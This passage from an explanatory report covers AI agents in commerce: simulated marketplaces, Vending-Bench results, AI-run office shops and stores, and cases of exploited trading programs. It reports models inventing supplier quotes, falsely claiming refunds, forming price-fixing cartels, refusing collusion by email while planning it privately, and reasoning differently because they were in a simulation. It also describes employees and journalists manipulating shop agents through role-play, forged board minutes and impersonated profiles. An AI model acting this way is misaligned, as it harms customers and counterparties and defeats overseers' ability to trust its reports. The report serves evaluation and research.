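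The cause was the order in which proposals arrived. When the researchers instead varied the order of identical businesses in the search results, the leading models chose almost evenly among them.

Accepting the first offer loses the customer money only when a later offer is better, but a seller who noticed the habit could make sure that this happened. Suppose that three restaurants can fill the $24 order above and that each would charge $10. One of them automates its replies so that its proposal always arrives first. It then raises its price a dollar at a time and watches for lost orders. At $14 the customer still gains $10, so an agent that takes the first worthwhile offer accepts, and the customer pays $4 more than either of the other restaurants would charge.

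The restaurant has not lied, so a filter for false claims or planted instructions would have nothing to block. The possible price increase would depend on the model, since each customer's agent has the items' average prices. Bansal and colleagues expect the bias to push businesses to compete on speed instead of quality or price. A market operator could remove the advantage of speed without changing any model by holding proposals for a minute and delivering them together.

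The bias may also explain why longer search results hurt customers. An agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to get an unsuitable proposal first.

Sellers could also study how product pages influence AI shoppers. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, reviews and labels. All the models chose products in the top row more often, but they differed in which column they favoured. They tended to avoid products marked as sponsored and choose those endorsed by the platform. The researchers then had another AI agent make small edits to product descriptions to suit AI buyers, and found that these edits could substantially increase a seller's share of sales. This comes closer to an adaptive test because the seller's agent tailored the text to the buyers without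 changing the product.

### Gaming a reputation system

Markets between people rely on ratings to discourage cheating. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ratings also restrain AI sellers. Every buyer and seller in the simulated market was GPT-4o. The platform set the prices, and only the seller knew a product's quality before the sale. A seller who described items honestly earned $4 on a high-quality one and $1 on a low-quality one. Passing off a low-quality item as high-quality earned the seller $6 and lost the buyer $4. Buyers could respond only with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which became public after a delay.

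Before sellers acted, the researchers asked them about their plans and checked the answers for five ways of abusing a reputation system. All the sellers planned to cheat near the end, when bad ratings would no longer reduce their sales. About 63 per cent planned to shed a bad record by returning under a new identity, and about 43 per cent planned to exploit the opening rounds, before any ratings were visible. Lei and colleagues cite a study that found a similar pattern among human sellers on eBay, whose negative feedback rose by 44 per cent before they left the site.

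Plans are weaker evidence than actions, and asking a model about the end of the game may give it the idea of cheating then. Sellers cheated in about 46 of 357 sales per run, or 13 per cent. But low-quality goods were most common in the first round, not the last, so the sellers' actions don't clearly match their stated plans.

The researchers then let sellers back a claim with a deposit, called a warrant. The deposit was $8 for a product advertised as high quality. A misled buyer could challenge the claim for $1 and collect the deposit, which turned the seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss. If buyers challenge a share q of false claims, a cheating seller earns 6 − 8q dollars per sale on average, so selling high-quality products honestly is more profitable once buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims.

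With warrants available, cheating fell to 14 of 462 sales, or 3 per cent. Buyers' total utility nearly doubled and sellers' profits rose by about a third. Both markets used the same model, so the result fairly directly supports the view that rules around a model can protect people who deal with it.

The size of the effect is much less certain. In a further test, sellers read messages about financial pressure, such as a debt crisis or a price war. Without warrants, they made only 7 to 10 dishonest sales per run, compared with 46 in the original test, in which sellers could not communicate. Under a price war, warrants made little difference, with 8 dishonest sales per run compared with 10 without them. Each condition had only five runs, and whether sellers could communicate apparently mattered more than the financial pressure the researchers meant to study.

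### Running a vending machine for a year

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that also worked on Anthropic's trial of an AI-run shop with real customers, runs a longer test called Vending-Bench 2. A model starts with $500 and manages a simulated vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates prices by email, keeps the machine stocked and deals with complaints. The difficulties include daily fees and adversarial suppliers, according to Epoch AI. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

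The model's instructions tell it to do whatever it takes to maximise that balance, but they don't tell it to lie or collude. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Lukas Petersson, the chief executive of Andon Labs, argues that an ordinary business goal can make misconduct attractive without anyone asking for it. A model could reasonably read "whatever it takes" as permission to bluff, though.

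In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models each run a vending machine at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods and send money. They know that their rivals are AI systems, but not which models they are, because all of them use human names. Customers almost always buy the cheapest option, so the models have equally strong incentives to undercut one another and to agree not to.

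Claude Opus 4.6 set a record in early 2026 with an average of $8,018, against $5,478 for the previous leader, Gemini 3 Pro. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that the model did so partly by telling a customer it had processed a refund when it hadn't and by deceiving suppliers. Claude World, an unofficial fan site, quotes an exchange in which the model got a 40 per cent discount by telling a supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone, when it was also buying from others. In the Arena, the model recruited all three of its rivals into a price-fixing cartel.

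### Cartels and a broken agreement

Claude Fable 5 also deceived others, but it earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model scored below Opus 4.7 in the solo test, regardless of how much reasoning it was allowed, and finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena. The model invented a competing quote to get a better price from a supplier. It also planned to make a rival depend on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices.

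In five Arena runs, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never accepted one. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collusion, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to collude, but the share of its emails about coordination was also more than double Opus 4.8's.

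Fable 5's statements were a poor guide to its behavior. Early in one run it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in that run it considered proposing a deal that could pass as "market stabilization". NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes another case, in which the model refused by email to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices, so a regulator who read only the emails would have seen just the refusal.

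The phrase "even in a simulation" shows that the model was aware it was being tested. It also reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. Opus 4.8 sometimes reasoned that the simulation allowed price coordination, and at other times declined to collude because it expected a penalty. Models may behave worse in a simulation than in a real shop if they think nobody will be hurt, or better if they suspect that someone is grading them, so this awareness makes the results hard to interpret.

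In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 raised the solo record to $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it invented supplier bids in the process. Days earlier, according to TechFeed, Anthropic had announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both reports may be accurate, since a model can be honest in most tests but lie when doing so lowers the price of inventory.

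OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol won that month's Arena contest with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026).

Undercutting by one cent was enough because customers were so sensitive to price. Suppose 90 people a day want a drink and all buy the cheapest one. If the three machines charge $2.15, each sells 30 bottles and makes a $19.50 profit. If one drops its price to $2.14, it sells all 90 and makes $57.60, while the other two make nothing until they react. Sol's strategy depended on first having the agreement, which kept rivals' prices high enough for a small cut to be very profitable.

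Unlike Magentic Marketplace, the Arena tests models against rivals like Sol that react to what they do and profit from their mistakes. It is still a weaker test than a search for the best opponent, because no rival can practise against a frozen copy of another. A few contests among three or four models also can't establish which one is hardest to exploit.

### Deceiving and being deceived

In the vending tests, models from several developers formed cartels, and some Claude models lied to suppliers or withheld refunds without being told to. All of these models had received some form of preference training, which evidently did not make them nice to everyone. Ankit's essay describes models as agreeable with everyone and therefore easy to exploit, and these results don't fit the first part of that description.

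Models that deceive others can still be deceived. Opus 5 invented supplier bids in its solo runs, but in the Arena it accepted Sol's price floor and was immediately undercut. In another contest, GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, obtained a rival's strategy by posing as a teammate. If GLM-5 misstated which company had made it, it may have been confused rather than lying. ZenMux's *Data Explorer* records 50,700 answers from 48 models about their own identity, and 8 per cent of those answers named the wrong developer. Z.ai's models claimed to come from another company more often than other companies' models claimed to come from Z.ai. Either way, the rival gave away its strategy because it acted on a claim it hadn't checked.

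A model can invent a price quote in one sentence, but recognising an invented quote requires checking it against other suppliers, past invoices or the other side's incentives. A model can be good at inventing quotes and poor at detecting them, so training it to bargain more ruthlessly would not necessarily make it harder to fool.

The best evidence for Ankit's argument comes from Claude Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the model no longer lied or bullied as earlier Claude models had, and that it fixed prices less often. Yet Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

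Opus 4.8 had other problems that make it harder to conclude that training for honesty had made it gullible. It often left its machine mostly empty, overpriced its drinks and rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. Andon Labs suspects that its memory was the cause. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it ran out of space more than twice as often and had to replace its earlier messages with a summary. A summary can omit the details of a bad deal, which would make the model easier to cheat again. With less reasoning, Opus 4.8 earned much more, though still less than Opus 4.7.

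Memory probably doesn't explain everything. According to a post on X collected by Backlist, Anthropic's report on Opus 4.8 lists robustness against adversarial agents among the model's weaknesses. Opus 4.8 was nonetheless aggressive with its competitors. After agreeing on prices with two other machines, it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent, and when a rival broke the agreement, it threatened a price war that the rival would lose first.

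## Shops and marketplaces that AI agents ran for real customers

Customers of a real shop invent their own tricks, unlike the simulated wholesalers that defrauded Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout.

The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Its instructions were to make a profit, and they included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs restocked the fridge and also posed as the wholesalers without telling the model.

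The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make the model misbehave. It refused their orders for sensitive items and their requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but they had much more success haggling. Some talked it into issuing discount codes, which others then used to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away some items, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube.

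The craze for metal cubes began as one employee's joke. The model quoted prices for the cubes without checking what they cost, then bought many of them and sold them at a loss. This caused the steepest fall in the shop's net worth. Other mistakes involved no trickery. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, the model replied only that it would keep the request in mind, although the six cans cost $15 online.

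The model didn't stick to its corrections. One employee asked why the shop gave Anthropic staff 25 per cent off when they made up 99 per cent of its customers. The model agreed that this was a problem and announced that it would end discount codes. Within days it was offering them again, so a customer whose trick had stopped working could have waited until it worked again.

### Attacks in other offices

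Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven vending machines that AI agents ran in the offices of AI companies and similar businesses. The machines had more than 500 users, and the agents used six AI models. At each site, people usually tried to fool the agents several times a day.

One agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, held a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1. A customer who wanted nothing in stock asked to buy credit for later, and the agent offered $50 of credit for $1. A second customer ordered 1,000 of these, or $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 with that credit. It cancelled the happy-hour orders only after someone asked whether the offer was financially viable and after it wrote to Andon Labs for advice.

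Other users exploited the software around the model. Agents could see people's names on Slack but had no other way to tell them apart. Some users copied the profile of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody received one, because a human had to approve every purchase. This is good evidence that rules around the model can provide protection even when the agent is completely fooled.

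### New tools and a manager

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes a better-equipped shop, in which Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the original model. The agent could always see what it had paid for its stock, keep records on customers and compare suppliers in a web browser. It could also send payment links, so that customers paid before it ordered their goods. Anthropic added no new defences against manipulation.

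Trade with good-faith customers improved greatly. The shop found the items people asked for and usually sold them at a profit, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare. It opened branches in New York and London. According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was requiring the model to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Quotes became higher and waits longer, but both were more realistic.

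Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a manager, a second model called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and whose approval the shopkeeper needed for financial decisions. After the manager was added, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved. The manager turned down more than 100 of the shopkeeper's requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many.

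While discounts fell, refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each gave up the whole price of an item. A 20 per cent discount on a $10 item costs the shop $2, whereas a refund costs it $10, so one extra refund cancels the saving from five avoided discounts. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable in spite of its manager. Even the fall in discounts may not have been the manager's doing, because Anthropic had improved the shopkeeper's instructions and employees had grown tired of asking for deals.

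### A vote and an onion contract

The employees had switched to other tricks. When the shop held a vote to name its new manager, an employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague then claimed that their whole part of the company had voted for that name. The shopkeeper accepted the claim without evidence, such as a list of voters or messages from a few of them.

The colleague next proposed changing the manager's name to "Big Mihir". The model seems to have confused naming the manager with choosing one, and it announced that Mihir was now the chief executive. The people running the trial had to give the job back to Seymour Cash. The colleague had needed only one false claim about other people's votes, and the same trick would also work in politics if nobody checked the count.

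In another case, a product engineer asked for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The manager researched wholesale prices and proposed 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere in January. If the market price was higher than 65 cents, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it was lower, the engineer would pay the shop.

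The shop would have been betting on the price of onions. At $1.00 a pound in January, for example, it would have owed $140 without selling anything. The Onion Futures Act of 1958 also bans such contracts in the United States. Neither model flagged this, and the manager praised the idea and suggested using it for other goods. The manager cancelled the plan when another employee mentioned the law.

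### Why the manager made the same mistakes

Anthropic notes that the manager shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots, and attributes this to both using the same underlying model. A second check helps most when it fails in different cases from the first. If two checkers each miss 30 per cent of bad deals, only 9 per cent get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 30 per cent still do when their mistakes are identical.

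Two copies of a model will probably both favor the same clever-looking contract, though different instructions can make them behave somewhat differently, and the manager did refuse some requests. The copies also encouraged each other. Anthropic sometimes found that the two had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". In both the onion case and the happy hour, a person raised the useful objection.

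A third agent, which designed T-shirts and other company merchandise, was more successful. Anthropic thinks this was partly because its job was clearly separate from the shopkeeper's, which left the shopkeeper free to concentrate on food and drink. Separate roles help with workload but wouldn't protect either agent from a convincing lie.

### The Wall Street Journal newsroom

By late 2025, Anthropic's employees were losing interest in tricking the shop, so the company offered the Wall Street Journal a shop of its own. The three-week trial began in mid-November. Stern (2025), *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine*, is an account by the reporter who looked after the machine. The Greek newspaper To Vima republished it in full.

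The first version used Sonnet 3.7. It kept to its rules while only a handful of people were in the Slack channel, but its resistance weakened after nearly 70 journalists joined. Over more than 140 messages, investigations reporter Katherine Long persuaded it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, in a basement at Moscow State University. It then declared a free-for-all that was supposed to last a day.

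Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, extended the giveaway. He told the model that it was breaking a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging. No such rule existed, but the model cut every price to zero. Around the same time it approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them away. By then the shop was more than $1,000 in debt, although the newsroom later returned the PlayStation.

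After a week, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 and added the manager. For a while the new shopkeeper turned down requests for lower prices and special orders. Long then produced a document stating that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the newspaper's employees, along with forged minutes in which its board suspended the manager's approval powers and stopped all sales for profit. The shopkeeper passed the documents on to the manager, which eventually accepted them, and everything became free again.

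Sonnet 4.5 and the manager had made ordinary haggling harder, so Long attacked the manager's authority. That authority existed only in text, and the models could not reliably tell a real board decision from a forged one. A price floor in the checkout software would have stopped this attack, but it would not have prevented every loss, because the first shopkeeper also gave away goods it had bought at full price.

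Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the model might have failed because its context window, the text it can process at once, had filled up, making it easier for the model to lose track of its goals. Anthropic also said that this version had fewer safeguards than its public version. Nobody reran the trial with a shorter history or the usual safeguards, so it's unclear how much either factor mattered.

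### Was training for helpfulness to blame?

To explain the failures in its own office, Anthropic also speculated in its first report that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. It still suspected this in its second report, where it compared the models' decisions to those of a friend who wants to be nice. Andon Labs, which is more confident, calls all its agents very sycophantic and says it is often obvious that developers trained them to be helpful chatbots rather than to run a business.

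The shopkeepers' behavior fits this explanation, since they were often generous when it made no business sense. They also invented things to satisfy people. When an Andon Labs founder asked one agent who set its prices, it described a pricing team and made up names for four members. But no trial tested whether this training was the cause, which would require running the same shop with two versions of a model that differed only in that training.

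Other causes clearly contributed too. The first shopkeeper could lose track of what it had paid for its stock, and giving later models this information helped without any change to their training. The MacBook trick worked because the software hid the difference between two users. Some Claude models also lied to suppliers in Vending-Bench despite their training, which gives another reason for doubt. They may be agreeable with customers who ask for help and ruthless with suppliers. The office shops could not have revealed this because Andon Labs played the wholesalers.

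### A market with agents on both sides

In Project Deal, the staff market described earlier, agents acted for both buyers and sellers. Anthropic ran it in December 2025 and published the results in April 2026. Claude interviewed each of the 69 employees for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each employee had a $100 budget. The agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack for a week without consulting the employees.

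Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. People exchanged goods only for the market's 186 deals, which came from one of the all-Opus runs. The comparison between the models therefore relies partly on deals that nobody carried out, but it used random assignment, which the shops lacked.

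Participants completed about two more deals when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer, each more than a tenth of the average price of about $20. One participant's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The price estimates include only items that sold, so they could exaggerate the effect if Opus was also better at finding promising trades.

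People's rankings of their results, like their fairness ratings, gave little sign that they had noticed the weaker model. Of the 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 those of their Haiku run. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had set asking prices about $26 higher. After accounting for this, Anthropic found a difference of about $1, which could easily be chance. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less either. The participants chose their own bargaining style, and the sample was small, so a modest effect is still possible.

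General instructions to be tough apparently help much less than instructions tested on the target, which would explain why this result differs from that of the bargaining games by Wang and colleagues. In those games, new instructions greatly increased the opponent's profit, but a search had tailored them to one particular target. The employees gave general advice, such as to negotiate hard and start low, before anyone knew who would be on the other side.

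A market where colleagues trade small belongings is a mild test. One participant asked his agent not to haggle much because he wanted his co-workers to think well of him. Nobody lost a job or business over a bad deal, and participants could not practise against each other's agents before the market opened. Even so, agents made odd purchases. One bought its owner the same snowboard he already had, a mistake it would have avoided by asking him first.

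### Shops open to the public

Andon Labs has since opened businesses whose customers are mostly strangers, starting with Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store* quotes the company as saying that vending machines had become too easy for the best models. But just four months earlier, the Journal's reporters had talked an AI-run vending machine into giving everything away.

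According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders signed a three-year lease on a shop at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company credit card. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie* (2026), a Polish article that draws on New York Times reporting, says that Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and that the shop opened on 10 April. The goods had no price tags, so customers picked up a telephone and asked the agent for prices. It charged $28 for a printed mug and $14 for a handful of pistachios.

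Customers ask for prices by phone, which gives each of them a chance to haggle or lie, so the shop could have been a useful test, but reports describe poor trade. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a report by the news site SFGATE that Luna's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 by September. SFGATE's reporter visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers and little worth buying. None of these accounts mentions a customer talking Luna into a bargain.

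The staff may have had more opportunity to take advantage of the agent than the customers did. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy and then forgotten it. The employee had also left the shop unattended and charged snacks to its credit card, according to SFGATE. A manager that forgets its own rules is easy to exploit, though nothing suggests that the employee knew Luna had forgotten the policy and planned around that.

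A café in Stockholm, run by an agent based on Google's Gemini and staffed by human baristas, has had similar problems. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that the café opened in mid-April and by May had made more than $5,700 in sales, but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of the agent's ordering mistakes, which included ordering 120 eggs when the café had no stove.

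Human staff may also shield these agents from customers, since a clerk who sees someone trying to buy a $28 mug for $1 can object before the customer leaves. One San Francisco clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist.

### What improvised attacks can and cannot measure

People in these trials, which did not follow a list of known attacks, used tactics that a test designer would probably have missed, such as forging board minutes, copying a Slack profile and paying for store credit with the credit itself. Several of these tricks depended on features of a real workplace that bargaining games leave out, such as a chat system and a company hierarchy.

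The trials are much weaker as measurements. Anthropic changed its shop's model, tools, instructions and management, often at overlapping times, while customers were changing their behaviour. Neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs published how many attacks failed, so nobody can calculate how often attacks succeeded. People are also likely to retell the most entertaining stories, which probably overrepresent successful attacks.

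The businesses were small. Andon Labs' seven machines had sold just over $14,000 worth of goods by August 2025. Its staff could also cancel the worst deals. Most attackers wanted a free snack or a good story, so they boasted about their tricks in a shared channel where the operators could read about them. A supplier who found the same weakness would have reason to keep quiet and overcharge by a few per cent on every order.

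## Trading, pricing and shopping systems in real markets

People who exploit a company's software for profit rarely disclose it, so most public evidence from real markets comes from regulators, courts and companies that had to explain a loss. Several of these cases involved programs that followed written rules and did not learn from data, which makes them good evidence of how people adapt to a program but weak evidence about modern AI.

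### Spoofing

An exchange's order book lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. Many trading programs use it to predict where the price is heading. If sellers offer far more than buyers want, a program may expect the price to fall and lower its own prices. Spoofing means placing orders to mislead such programs (or people) and cancelling them before anyone can accept them.

*Anti-Spoofing Enforcement 2018 Year in Review* (2019) describes the spoofing pattern that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), an American regulator, looks for. For example, a trader places a small, genuine buy order near the market price, then a large sell order that makes supply seem to have jumped. Once other traders have filled the small order, the trader cancels the large one.

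The gain from each trade can be small. The E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of American shares, moves in steps worth $12.50 per contract, so buying 100 contracts one step cheaper saves $1,250. A spoofer has to repeat the trick many times, and the exchange's design makes that easier. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that the public order book shows the quantities offered at ten price levels on each side, but not who placed the orders. A program reading it therefore can't simply learn to ignore a trader who always cancels.

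Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from London, automated the method. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his software typically kept four to six very large sell orders in the E-mini's order book, starting at least three or four price steps above the best asking price. When the price moved, the software moved the orders too, so they stayed visible but were unlikely to be filled.

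Sarao admitted manipulating the price on at least 12 days between 2010 and 2014 and attempting to do so tens of thousands of times. A court ordered him to pay more than $38 million, and he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. His software followed written rules. Nobody has published how the programs it misled worked, so it is unclear whether any had learned from data.

### The crash of May 2010

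One of those 12 days was 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of large American companies lost about 1,000 points in less than five minutes and recovered almost all of them within the next fifteen. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent in three minutes, then returned to about $40 a minute later.

The staffs of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission published the official explanation that September in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Their account, which Kirilenko and colleagues quote, involves a mutual fund company rather than an attacker. The company wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. Its program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

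Each minute, the program would try to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, so after a minute with 10,000 trades it would try to sell 900. This rule makes sense when high volume means many buyers. But much of the volume that afternoon came from high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds. They bought the first contracts, found few other buyers and began selling too. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that the fund's program reacted to the rising volume by selling faster.

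Kirilenko and colleagues found from records of every trade that the fast traders' pattern of buying and selling did not change as prices fell. The fast traders and slower market makers together never held a net position of more than about 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb what the fund was selling. The fall stopped after the exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. This suggests that a simple rule outside the trading programs can limit the damage, though other events at about the same time may have helped prices recover.

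In 2015 the CFTC alleged that Sarao had also contributed to the crash. His layering software was active for more than four hours in total that day. Its orders were worth between $170 million and just over $200 million, and made up 20 to 29 per cent of the sell side of the E-mini's order book. The software changed them more than 81,000 times, and buyers took only 81 contracts. The CFTC argued that these orders contributed to an extreme imbalance between sellers and buyers, which helped drive buyers away.

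Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another study called *The Flash Crash*, conclude that the crash would probably have happened without Sarao's orders. They reconstructed the E-mini's order book to the millisecond and confirmed that sell orders had piled up in the hour before the crash, but only at prices well away from the market price. On the sample days they studied, imbalances that deep in the book had almost no effect on later prices.

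The timing is also some evidence against a direct effect. Sarao's software cancelled its orders at 2:40 p.m. New York time, and the steepest fall began one or two minutes later. But buyers might already have left. Aldrich and colleagues also acknowledge that some programs may have been looking for imbalances deep in the order book, which they can't rule out because the firms keep the details of their programs secret.

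Sarao's confession establishes that he spoofed the market, but it is much weaker evidence of what caused the crash, because he made it as part of a settlement and couldn't have known how everyone else's software worked. When a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention in January 2020, the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) still reported only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

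### A false news post in April 2013

Trading programs also read the news, so someone can mislead them without placing an order. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow fell roughly 1 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly once the news agency and the White House said the story was false.

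Programs that scanned news for alarming words probably sped up the fall, since few people could have checked the story in that time. But human traders also saw the post, and nobody has published a breakdown of who sold. News-reading programs of that period were much cruder than today's language models. They generally matched words or scored a text's tone, using written rules or simple models trained on examples.

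A program could have avoided the loss by waiting for a second source. But if the news had been true, the program would have sold later than its competitors and at a lower price. The tradeoff is like the one in the betting game, where doubting every bet loses money against honest players.

A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility, and its aims appear to have been political. So although the case shows that someone could exploit automated trading for profit, it is not an example of that.

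### Adverse selection in automated home buying

A company can lose money to better-informed people even if nobody lies to it. Suppose it uses a model to value houses and offers every owner the model's estimate. The estimate is equally likely to be $10,000 too low, exactly right or $10,000 too high. Owners know what their houses are worth and accept only offers at or above that value.

Owners refuse low offers, so the company buys only the houses that its model valued correctly or overvalued. The model's average error is zero across all the houses, but it overvalues the ones the company buys by an average of $5,000.

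This is adverse selection, the tendency of better-informed parties to accept only the offers that are mistaken in their favour. An ordinary test on past sales would show no bias in the model. The owners only have to turn down bad offers. Unlike the applicants in strategic classification, they don't have to change anything or know how the model works.

The company could protect itself by offering $10,000 less than each estimate. It would then never overpay, but it would buy one house in three instead of two in three. In practice the problem is milder, because owners don't know exactly what their houses are worth and some will take less for a quick sale.

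Rising prices can hide the problem, and falling prices can make it worse. If every house gains $10,000 in value before the model adjusts, the errors become −$20,000, −$10,000 and zero. Only a third of owners accept, and the company overpays none of them. If every house instead loses $10,000, the errors become zero, +$10,000 and +$20,000. Every owner accepts, and the average overpayment doubles to $10,000.

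### Zillow Offers

In 2018 Zillow, an American property-listing company, began buying houses from their owners to renovate and resell. Its valuations relied heavily on models trained on past sales, so this case is more relevant to machine learning than the fund's selling program is.

Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow Offers bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032. It lost about $304 million that quarter because it had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for. In November, Zillow announced that it would close the business and cut a quarter of its workforce.

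In a post quoted in Value the Markets' *Zillow share price down 20% as Q3 results disappoint* (2021), JD Ross, a co-founder of the rival home buyer Opendoor, blamed Zillow's failure on a huge adverse selection problem caused by Opendoor's more accurate valuations. This is plausible because an owner can ask both companies for an offer and take the higher one. If one company's offers are usually accurate, the other will mostly buy houses it has overvalued. But Ross was trying to persuade investors that Zillow's failure did not mean Opendoor was failing too, and his post gave no figures.

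Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the market, saying that house prices had proved far less predictable than the company expected. According to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, Zillow had concluded that it couldn't reliably forecast prices six months ahead and that the home-buying business needed too much capital. American house prices had risen by a record 19.9 per cent in the year to August 2021, and Fortune (2021) reported that the boom was slowing. A model that forecasts continued fast growth will overvalue houses as soon as growth slows, even if prices don't fall.

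Zillow also had trouble renovating the houses it had bought. Newsday's *Zillow to close its home-flipping division, lay off 25% of staff* reports that two weeks before announcing the closure, the company had paused buying because of a backlog, which it attributed to shortages of labour and supplies. Such delays would have forced it to hold houses for longer and rely on forecasts further into the future.

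Bank of America examined more than 300 homes that Zillow had bought and listed for sale, and found that Zillow had severely overpaid in some markets (Kahn, 2021, *Zillow’s house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities*). Owners in those cities may have mainly accepted offers that were too high, or local prices may have started to fall. The sample left out houses that Zillow had already sold, which were probably its better purchases.

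Data on the offers that owners refused would help separate the two causes. If the market alone caused the loss, Zillow should have overvalued the houses it failed to buy about as much as those it bought, but if owners were mainly accepting offers that were too high, it should have overvalued the houses it bought by much more. Without that comparison, the loss shows that Zillow's forecasts were wrong but not how much its sellers knew. The two causes probably reinforced each other, as in the example above, because when price growth slows, more offers are too high and owners accept more of them.

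### Exploiting cryptocurrency bots

Zillow's sellers could profit without any plan, but prosecutors said the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno spent months preparing to take about $25 million from automated cryptocurrency traders in April 2023. The trading took place on Ethereum, a network that records transactions in batches called blocks. Anyone can see many of the transactions waiting for the next block.

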